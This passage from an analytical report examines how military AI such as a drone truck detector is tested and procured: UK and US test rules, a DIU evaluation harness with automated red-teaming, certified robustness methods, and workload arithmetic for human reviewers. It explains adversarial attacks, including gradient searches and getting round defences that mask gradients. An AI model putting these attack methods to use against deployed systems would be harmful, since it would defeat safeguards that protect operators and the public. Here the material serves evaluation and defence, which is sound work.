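- Independent test data must have no instance in common with the other three, and the testers must keep them from the developers.

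The independent test set must represent real operations and contain unfamiliar examples. If the developers trained the truck detector on summer footage, the testers might add pictures of trucks in snow. The developers never see these pictures, so they cannot tune the detector to them.

The ban on common instances is easy to check but has a gap. A drone that films one parked truck for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 nearly identical images. A careless team could put half of them in the training set and half in the independent set without repeating an image, and the detector would score well because the test images nearly match those it was trained on. JSP 936 narrows the gap by advising teams to collect verification data separately from training data where possible.

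The manual also requires a test strategy to report specific measures, including accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real trucks that the detector finds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a truck. A detector that never raises an alert is 99 per cent accurate but has a recall of zero. One that finds 90 of the trucks and raises 60 false alerts has a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent (90 of 150 alerts). The manual sets no minimum for any of the three measures. Developers repeat the training until the model reaches the values in the programme's own requirements, so the test is easy to pass if those values are low.

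### A security framework through contracts

In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. *CMMC For AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the risks to cover: supply chain weaknesses such as data poisoning, deliberate tampering and accidental exposure of data. The protection extends to source code, training data and model weights.

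The Pentagon must then put the framework into its procurement regulations and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme that assesses how contractors protect sensitive information. The framework would bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Under the certification scheme, proof would probably be an assessment of a contractor's security measures. Such an assessment can show that outsiders cannot easily alter the detector's training pictures, which addresses one source of poisoning. It does not show whether painted panels fool the detector or whether analysts can keep up with it. Section 1513 therefore covers part of the robustness demand but not scalability or human factors. It also requires the department to weigh the benefit of new security rules against slower development.

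The act sets no deadline for the framework, but the Pentagon had to draw up a timetable and report to Congress by 16 June 2026. The certification scheme began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took until autumn 2025 to complete, so contractors may wait years for the AI version.

A related instruction on software development took effect sooner, on 8 September 2026. It allows AI coding services for proprietary software only if their developers followed the department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified and record the models and versions they used. MeriTalk does not connect the instruction with section 1513.

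Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) still listed the fiscal 2027 authorisation act among the pending bills in mid-November 2026, so the act had not yet changed any requirements. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon was still seeking additions to its legislation in early December. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons earlier in the year, but a committee vote does not bind contractors.

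### Thirty days to field a new model

Meanwhile, the Pentagon committed to adopting AI faster than its test rules provide for. On 9 January 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes their common aim as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. The strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, within 30 days of release, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that may waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring.

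The board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, so it cannot set aside an act of Congress, including section 1513 and the laws that require operational tests of major weapons programmes. It could presumably waive rules that come from the department's own manuals, such as the rule that testers must keep a secret data set.

Supporters of speed argue that delay also puts soldiers at risk. In a memorandum on counter-drone equipment dated 28 September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials must grant interim or time-limited approval while the paperwork continues. No service may repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates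 a new risk.

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let b be the loss for each month of waiting, t the length of a test in months, q the chance that the test finds a serious fault that engineers then fix, and L the loss that the fault would have caused. The test is worth its time when

q × L > b × t

Suppose, using invented figures, that each month of waiting leads to two deaths, and that a three-month test has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would kill 100 people. The test would save ten lives on average, while the delay would lead to six deaths. If waiting led to four deaths a month, the delay would lead to twelve, and the commander should field the system at once. The monthly loss from waiting, b, is high for a base under nightly drone attack but usually low for a language model that drafts staff summaries, so the argument for rushing counter-drone equipment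 does not apply to every frontier model. The chance of finding a serious fault, q, is hardest to estimate for a new model with no service record.

*War on the Rocks* accepts that much of the old delay was wasteful. Permission to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while models change every few months. But it objects to cutting evaluation. If nobody has mapped a model's failures, operators learn to distrust the model and work around it, which defeats the purpose of deploying it quickly. A single test before deployment is also inadequate for generative models, because they do many tasks and change often. NSPM-11 added a demand that AI be reliable, robust and controllable, but the commentary found that the memorandum named no responsible office and directed no money to the work, at a time when the Pentagon's test offices had lost staff. The department also missed its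 July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects.

Over 30 days, the 299 faultless trials needed for a 99 per cent pass mark come to about ten a day, and the 2,995 needed for 99.9 per cent come to about 100 a day. A computer can run that many test questions in an hour, but a unit in the field cannot stage 100 independent engagements a day. Thirty days may therefore be enough for an automated check, provided the questions are ready before the model is released, but it is far too short for most operational tests with troops.

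### The evaluation harness

The Pentagon has tried to buy the tools for such ready-made tests. In early 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness and a set of benchmarks. A harness is software that gives every model the same tasks, then records and scores the results. ExecutiveGov reported that the project was called Mystic Depot and that proposals were due by 24 March.

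DIU wanted a standard interface for connecting any contractor's model. The benchmarks had to start from the capabilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks and define what a good score is. Companies also had to propose methods for material at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels, and make the benchmarks hard to game. The baseline scores were to come from openly available models.

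The notice is unusual in asking for a comparison between people alone, AI alone and the two together. Peck, writing for *Military Times*, quotes its demand to find out whether human-AI teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". If H, A and T are the scores of people, AI and team, the question is whether

T > max(H, A)

Suppose analysts working alone find 80 per cent of the important reports in a pile of captured documents, a language model alone finds 88 per cent, and analysts using the model find 85 per cent. Testers who compared the team only with the analysts alone would call it a success. Including the model's own score shows that the analysts, on balance, made its answers worse, perhaps by rejecting correct ones. The commander might still keep the analysts in the process for legal reasons, but he would know that the team misses more important reports than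 the model does alone.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between scores of 85 and 88 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers need about 2,000 independent cases for each arrangement. At ten minutes a case, the team would need about 330 working hours to complete its share. Two or three analysts could do that within 30 days, and the figures for people alone could be collected in advance. The harness could therefore make the strategy's deadline workable for desk tasks of this kind, if trained analysts and unused cases are ready when a model appears. DIU also wanted experts to assess workload and usability, which would show whether team members had to exhaust themselves to reach their score.

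To test robustness, the harness must simulate operational stress and a degraded network in a controlled, reproducible way. Testers could cut the connection for 40 seconds in every five minutes and repeat the same interruptions with each model. One model might resume its task, while another starts again or acts on an outdated report. Live radio links would expose each model to different conditions, but a simulation includes only the faults its designers thought of.

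The harness must also support automated red-teaming, in which software sends adversarial prompts and known attack patterns to the model. Automation lets testers repeat thousands of attacks after every update. If the attacks come from a fixed library, a vendor can train a model to refuse them but leave it vulnerable to slight variations. Adaptive attacks require software or people who change their method after each failure.

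Peck and *ExecutiveGov* wrote before the deadline for proposals, so neither names a winner. The system does not seem to have entered service quickly. After the missed July demonstrations, *War on the Rocks* stated that the department had no independent benchmarking infrastructure and relied on vendors' benchmarks. DIU's notice is evidence of what the Pentagon thinks it needs to measure, but no results from the harness have established how any model performs.

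The fixed numbers in the American documents are mostly deadlines. Performance thresholds are left to individual programmes, as they are in Britain.

| Instrument | Measurable threshold | Process required |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | No fixed figure; projects set their own targets, and may use the performance of the replaced method | Threat analysis, separate verification data, human factors acceptance criteria, approval according to risk |
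| Directive 3000.09 | None; "sufficient confidence" | Verification, realistic testing, senior reviews that the deputy secretary can waive |
| Manual 5000.101 | No performance figure; no shared instances between independent test data and other sets | Tests of model, whole system and human-machine team; attacks in live fire tests |
| Section 1513 | None in the statute | Security framework, then contract rules and certification |
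| January 2026 strategy | 30 days from a model's release to its adoption | Waivers of non-statutory requirements |
| DIU harness notice | No pass mark; compares the team's score with people alone and AI alone | Simulated network faults, automated red-teaming, benchmarks for each mission |
| NATO certification standard | None as of 2024, when it was in development | Still to be settled |

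## What can be calculated: robustness guarantees, processing speed and review workload

The official rules leave performance thresholds to individual programmes, so engineers have to work out which thresholds a system could meet. They can do some of this before anyone builds a drone. They can prove mathematically that certain changes to an image will not alter a classifier's output, and they can calculate how much data a radio link must carry or how many analysts will be needed to review a stream of alerts.

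### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the model got the original right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show how this can happen. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a score above zero means "truck".

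Assume that the image has 10,000 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and that the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. The attacker changes every value by 0.03, which is about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. He darkens the values with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so that each change lowers the score. The total shift is

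ε × m × n = 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3.0

where ε is the change to each value, m the average size of a weight and n the number of values. A truck with a score of 2 now scores −1, and the model misses it.

Random noise of the same strength does far less damage because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is 0.03 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A detector that works well on grainy camera images can therefore still fail under a deliberate attack.

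For a linear model, the same sum also guarantees that any truck scoring above 3.0 is safe from every change of up to 0.03 per value. Engineers can establish this without trying any attacks.

Deep networks are harder to analyse, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the explanation to apply to them too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this because it found that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions an attacker uses. The linear example shows that many tiny changes are enough to fool a model, but it may not explain why a particular deep network fails.

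Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that robustness is ill-defined. They list three common measures of an attack's size. L0 is the number of values changed, L2 is the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞ is the largest change to any one value. The attack on the linear model has an L0 of 10,000, an L2 of 3 and an L∞ of 0.03. A sticker that turns 100 values from black to white has an L0 of 100, an L2 of 10 and an L∞ of 1. The sticker is the smaller attack by L0 but the larger by L2 and L∞, so a requirement about "small changes" has to name the measure.

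### Training against the worst case

The usual way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed its aim as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, which is the part of the threat model that appears in the formula. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the images the model will process. The inner part (max) is a search for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part (min) is a search for the parameters that keep the average damage lowest.

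Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to solve the inner part. The program starts from a random change within S and calculates which small adjustment to each value would raise the loss. It takes a step in that direction, moves back to the nearest allowed change if the step went outside S, and repeats. They then used the altered images as training data.

If the loss is small for every change in S, no permitted attack can succeed, but it is hard to know whether a search has found the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of five sample images and kept reaching similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients would do much better, but they could not rule out isolated changes that produce a much higher loss. A search like this gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, because an attacker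 may find a more damaging change. A guarantee requires an upper limit, which has to come from a proof.

### Randomised smoothing step by step

The best-known proof of this kind for large networks uses randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any image classifier into one with a guarantee. Suppose the software on the drone cuts out a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels around each candidate and classifies it. To certify one such image, engineers proceed as follows:

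1. They train the classifier on noisy images, so that it learns to recognise trucks through the noise.
2. They make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels the copies, and the engineers note the most common label.
3. They make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the classifier gives that label.
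4. From the count they calculate pA, a cautious lower limit on the probability of the winning label, and pB, an upper limit on the probability of any other. The simplest choice is pB = 1 − pA.
5. If pA is above one half, the program returns the winning label and a radius R. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Assume that σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change with a Euclidean size below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's label, however clever the attacker and however much he knows about the model.

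The proof works because the noise is much larger than the change, so the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily and the two votes cannot differ much. Cohen and his co-authors worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. With two classes, a change of size d leaves the winner with at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) of the votes. In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves the truck label with at least 75 per cent of the votes, and one of size 0.64 leaves it with at least half. They also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

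The truck example needs a much larger guaranteed radius. The cropped image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the enemy changes 1 per cent of them by 0.5 each, which makes a clearly visible patch of about 22 by 22 pixels. The Euclidean size of that change is 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19, some 30 times the guaranteed radius. To stay within that radius, the enemy would have to fade the patch until each value changed by only four of the 255 brightness steps.

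More noise would enlarge the radius but also hide the truck. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ at the confidence level Cohen and colleagues used. A radius of 19 would need a σ of about 5, five times the difference between black and white.

The guarantee doesn't cover the faint change from the linear example either, because changing all 150,528 values by 0.03 gives a Euclidean size of 11.6. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) acknowledges the same mismatch in its tests, which limit the attack by L∞ and the certificate by L2. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes. To cover the panels on the trucks, the guarantee would have to limit the area that changes and allow any colours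 within it.

The guarantee has other limits even inside the radius. The certificate shows that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so if the classifier mistakes a snow-covered truck for a rock, the certificate only guarantees that it will keep making that mistake. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, because it is based on a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain. If the system passes uncertain images to an analyst, the enemy can use this to overload the analyst.

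### The cost and the best results

Certification on this scale is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images. At 110 seconds per image, certifying every frame of a 30-frame-a-second video as it arrives would require 3,300 processors. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times faster certification using an approximation of the network, but the video would still require about 330 processors.

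A smoothed classifier needs much less computation to give an answer without a certificate than with one. Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image using 100 noisy copies, but it abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary images. Developers will therefore normally certify test images in advance, not live video. The resulting percentage applies to those test images and is weak evidence about frames from a valley that looks different.

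That percentage is the certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that holds up to a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 37 per cent on ImageNet at radius 1.0. Most later gains come from using diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images, or from borrowing their training methods. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 51.2 per cent at the same radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 64 per cent, but from only 100 images, so the true figure could lie between about 54 and 73 per cent.

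An alternative to smoothing limits how far a network's output can move when its input moves a given distance, and it needs no random copies. The largest ratio of output movement to input movement is called the Lipschitz constant, K. If a score above zero means "truck", an image with a positive score s is still classified as a truck after any change within a radius of s/K. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 20 layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 give a K of about 3,300 and a radius too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this with a network whose layers never stretch distances. Its guarantee is certain rather than probable, but at radius 1.0 it covers only 22.4 per cent of ImageNet images.

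*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 45.7 per cent at that radius. This figure is weaker evidence than a proved bound because it depends on an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low.

| Source | Basis of the guarantee | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
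| Cohen and colleagues | Sample of noisy copies | 49% | 37% |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model* | Sample of noisy copies | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | Sample of noisy copies | 74% | 64% |
| *Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures* | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Not reported | 45.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Proved Lipschitz constant | Not reported | 22.4% |

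Rankings also depend on who runs the test. *Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures* lists an older diffusion method, DensePure, at 67.0 per cent certified accuracy for radius 1.0. In the tests reported in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, DensePure with five votes per decision reached 38.4 per cent and took 52 minutes per image. A contractor who quotes a certified accuracy should also state the radius, the number of images and the computing time.

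These figures alone are hardly enough to accept a truck detector. At best, the guarantee covers about two-thirds of photographs, and only for changes much fainter than a painted panel. The certified share is still useful as a lower bound, since images without a certificate may also withstand attack. It is also the only kind of robustness figure that a later, better attack cannot overturn.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

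Adversarial training and smoothing both tend to make a model worse on ordinary images. Researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that, for some kinds of data, making a model robust reduces its accuracy. This happens when the model achieves high accuracy by adding up many weak clues, all of which an attacker can reverse. Suppose a truck's outline identifies it correctly 90 per cent of the time and the enemy cannot change the outline. There are also 10,000 faint texture clues, each of which averages +0.03 for a truck and −0.03 for anything else, with random variation of standard deviation 1. One clue alone is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. That average is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the attacker shifts every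 clue by 0.06, the average is three standard deviations on the wrong side and is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A robust model has to ignore the texture and use only the outline, which limits its accuracy to 90 per cent.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) traces this line of argument to work by Tsipras and colleagues and by Ilyas and colleagues. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that, for linear models, Javanmard and colleagues worked out the exact trade-off and set limits on the accuracy any algorithm can reach.

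These proofs apply to particular kinds of data, and nobody has shown that they apply to pictures of trucks. A person recognises a truck accurately and is not fooled by a change of 0.03 in brightness, which suggests that a model could be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran attributes the loss of accuracy to models that are too simple, according to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026). Mądry and colleagues likewise found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Additional unlabelled images can also improve the balance between accuracy and robustness, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning*.

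The results of Hu and colleagues give some support to both sides. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making their network four times as wide raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and its certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. But a designer still had to choose how strong an attack to prepare for, because training for a larger radius lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Their largest network labelled 57.0 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images correctly when trained for a radius of about 0.14, and 41.0 per cent when trained for a radius of 1.0.

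As a method nears its limit, each further gain in robustness also requires a much larger loss of accuracy on clean images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training a small image classifier against stronger attacks than usual lowered its accuracy on clean images from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent, while raising its accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent.

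A programme should therefore expect to lose some ordinary accuracy with present methods, but should not assume that the loss is unavoidable. One office should set the pass marks for both disguised and undisguised trucks, because two offices may require a combination that no available model can reach.

### Bandwidth and delay

Large models suit robustness, but a drone has little room for them. Engineers still put a model on board, partly because of jamming and partly because of the amount of data that a camera produces. An uncompressed high-definition frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with 24 bits each. At 30 frames a second, that makes

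1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 30 ≈ 1.5 billion bits a second

or 1.5 gigabits. Four hundred drones would produce about 600 gigabits a second. Video compression reduces this greatly. The five megabits a second assumed earlier for each feed are a 300th of the raw rate, but compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and a distant truck may be little more than fine detail.

If the detector runs on the drone, it can examine every frame before compression and send only its alerts. If each alert were 20 kilobytes, containing a small picture, a position and a time, and the drone sent one every ten seconds, it would need 16 kilobits a second, about 1/300 of the compressed video's data rate.

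The limit on delay should depend on what the system's output controls. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers four metres in 200 milliseconds. If it sends each frame to a distant computer and waits that long for an answer, it would reach a tree three metres ahead before the answer arrived. The same delay makes little difference to an analyst who has to receive an alert within three seconds.

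An average delay can hide a growing queue. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. If the detector needs 50 milliseconds for each, it processes only 20 a second, and the backlog grows by ten frames every second. After a minute, 600 frames are waiting, and the newest will wait 30 seconds to reach the detector. The software has to drop frames deliberately, and the requirement should state how many it may drop and the longest delay allowed. Testers can also check whether the system stays within these limits under attacks that aim to slow the model down.

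Processing data on board reduces a drone's flight time. If a small drone uses 150 watts to hover and its computer uses 15, the computer shortens a 30-minute flight by almost three minutes, not counting the effect of its weight.

### Shrinking the model

To fit a network onto an edge device, engineers usually quantise it, prune it, or do both. Quantisation means storing the parameters less precisely. A network with 100 million parameters takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter and 100 megabytes at eight. Pruning means removing the parameters that seem to matter least, often those closest to zero.

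The linear model from earlier shows why quantisation can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. We assume that its weights lie between −0.05 and 0.05 and a typical input value is 0.5. Eight bits allow 256 different weights, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.0002. These errors are randomly positive or negative and mostly cancel, so the score typically changes by about 0.006. Four bits allow only 16 different weights, and the typical change is about 0.1, which is enough to change some close decisions.

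However, rounding the weights hardly affects the attack, because the attacker's shift of 3.0 depends on their total size, which stays nearly the same. A quantised linear model is therefore about as easy to fool as the original, even though its accuracy looks reassuring.

Pruning reduces the shift an attacker can cause, but it can also lower the scores of real trucks. Suppose engineers remove the smaller half of the weights and that these make up 15 per cent of the total size. The attacker's largest shift falls from 3.0 to 2.55. But the removed weights also helped the model to recognise trucks, so a real truck's score falls from 3.2. At 2.9 the truck is still safe, but at 2.4 the attack that failed on the full model succeeds. Engineers cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which will happen in a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found more robustness in larger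 networks, which is a reason for caution about pruning.

Making a model smaller can also sharply reduce its detection rate for a rare type of target while barely changing the average. Suppose 2 per cent of the trucks in a test are of a new type, and pruning reduces the detection rate for that type from 90 to 50 per cent. The overall rate falls by only 0.8 percentage points, which a test may not detect, although the new type may be the one the commander most wants to find.

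A certificate for the full model does not carry over to the compressed one. With randomised smoothing, engineers can repeat the vote on the compressed model to certify it, because the theorem holds for any classifier. A Lipschitz guarantee depends on exact properties of the layers, and rounding may disturb those properties. Hu and colleagues report that an earlier certified network sometimes failed numerically when they trained it at 16-bit precision, while their own trained stably. When teams consider the effects of compression, as the British and American rules tell them to, they should therefore test robustness as well as accuracy.

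### How many reviewers a stream of alerts needs

A faster detector moves the bottleneck to the people who check its output. If a system nominates 1,000 possible targets a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes 10,000 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so about seven reviewers have to be working at all times. With eight-hour shifts, the unit needs 21 people a day, without allowing for breaks or days off. For 5,000 nominations, it needs about 35 reviewers at any moment, or about 104 people a day.

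Seven reviewers are too few in practice because nominations arrive at uneven intervals. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times that vary around ten minutes, seven reviewers would be busy 99 per cent of the time and a nomination would wait almost three hours on average. An eighth reviewer would cut the average wait to about six minutes. A staffing requirement calculated by dividing the work by the hours available leaves no slack, so a mobile target is likely to have moved before its nomination is reviewed.

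If nominations rise to 5,000 and the staff stays at seven, the time per review must fall to two minutes. The unit would still obey an order to check every target, but it might no longer meet a required success rate.

### What share of alerts is real

How much reviewers can achieve depends on the alerts the detector sends them. If a detector examines 100,000 objects, of which 1 per cent are real targets, and detects 90 per cent of those targets, it finds 900 of the 1,000. If it also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the other 99,000 objects, it produces 4,950 false alarms. Only 900 of the 5,850 alerts, or about 15 per cent, are then real.

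In general, if b is the share of objects that are real targets (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the precision (the share of alerts that are real) is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Even a detector with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent gives poor results when real targets are rare. If 10 per cent of the objects were targets, as might be the case along a column of military vehicles, two-thirds of the alerts would be real. The detector can therefore be acceptable on a battlefield road but not over a city, where targets are rarer.

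If a reviewer then removes 80 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real targets, 855 real alerts and 990 false ones remain, so 46 per cent are real. If the reviewer removes only half of the false alarms, 2,475 of them remain and 26 per cent of the remaining alerts are real.

| Assumed review | Real targets passed on | False alarms passed on | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
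| None | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Removes 50% of false alarms | 855 | 2,475 | 26% |
| Removes 80% of false alarms | 855 | 990 | 46% |
| Two reviewers in turn, each removing 80% | 812 | 198 | 80% |

Even the better reviewer passes on more false targets than real ones. For 90 per cent of the targets passed on to be real, a single reviewer would have to remove about 98 per cent of the false alarms. Two reviewers in turn reach 80 per cent, but only if their mistakes are independent. If both look at the same blurred picture, they are likely to make the same mistake. Each reviewer also rejects some real targets, so the detector and the two reviewers together miss 188 of the original 1,000 real targets.

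A better detector may be the cheaper remedy. If developers cut its false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, daily alerts would fall from 5,850 to 1,395, and 65 per cent of them would be real before anyone reviewed them. At ten minutes per alert, the work would need about ten reviewers working continuously instead of 41.

### Where the inputs come from

The results of these simple formulas depend heavily on the inputs. Suppose testers estimated the 5 per cent false alarm rate from 100 objects, five of which triggered false alerts. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate lies between about 1.6 and 11.3 per cent, so the share of alerts that are real could be from 7 to 36 per cent. Narrowing that range requires a larger test on objects like those the detector will be used on.

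No theorem determines which changes the enemy will make. Engineers choose a set S that they can analyse, often defined by a limit on Euclidean distance, but the enemy can use any change that works, including those outside S. The enemy can also increase the reviewers' workload. If he sets out 2,000 cheap decoys and the detector reports 90 per cent of them, the reviewers have another 1,800 alerts to examine, which takes 300 hours at 10 minutes each. A false alarm rate measured without decoys would not have predicted this extra work.

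The calculation also holds the reviewer's success rate constant at every speed, although it probably depends on the workload. Seven people handling 5,850 alerts in a day have less than two minutes for each. A reviewer who removes 80 per cent of false alarms with ten minutes per alert may remove far fewer with two, or start to accept whatever the machine proposes. Experiments with operators can measure how the success rate changes with workload, and exercises and combat reports can supply the number of nominations to expect.

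## Computer experiments on attacks and defences

The guarantees in the previous section cover only faint changes to an image, and no theorem predicts how a detector will perform under other changes. Researchers therefore attack models on a computer and count the failures. They can repeat the same attacks whenever a developer changes the model.

### Setting up an experiment

An experiment needs a trained model, labelled images that the model did not train on, a threat model and an attack budget. Two public image collections are standard. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker who may change every value in the image slightly. The budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value, normally 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

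The researchers first measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model labels correctly. They then search for a change to each image, within the budget, that makes the model mislabel it. Robust accuracy is the share of all the images that the model still labels correctly under this attack. If a model labels 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 3,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 90 per cent and its robust accuracy is 60 per cent.

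Clean accuracy does not reliably indicate robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 in which one fast training method produced networks with a clean accuracy of 80 per cent and a robust accuracy of zero. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. In the same tests, networks trained with another method had a robust accuracy of 51.3 per cent under a standard gradient search but only 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that robust accuracy is very sensitive to the attack's settings. A contractor who quotes robust accuracy should therefore name both the attack and the budget.

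Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter. On ImageNet they therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a specific wrong label, chosen at random beforehand. For the truck detector, missing a truck is a failure, but confusing two types of truck may be harmless.

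### Why old attacks flatter new defences

A defence can pass a test by disabling the attack instead of strengthening the model. Projected gradient descent, the search from the previous section, follows the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each value in the image. If a defender rounds every brightness value to one of ten levels before the image reaches the network, most tiny adjustments change nothing, so the calculated slopes are zero and the search has no direction to follow. The network itself may still be as easy to fool as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the slopes, then test the altered image on the complete system.

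Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients. They re-tested nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on the effect. They broke six of these completely and one partly, without exceeding the attack budgets in the original papers. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent for four of the seven and to 5, 9 and 55 per cent for the others. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues, described in the previous section, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

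The re-test also produced two warning signs that are easy to check for. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so if the black-box attack works better, something is wrong with the white-box attack. An attacker who can change the image without limit could replace the truck with a photograph of a bus, so if accuracy does not fall to zero, the test is faulty. A procurement official can ask for both checks without understanding how the defence works.

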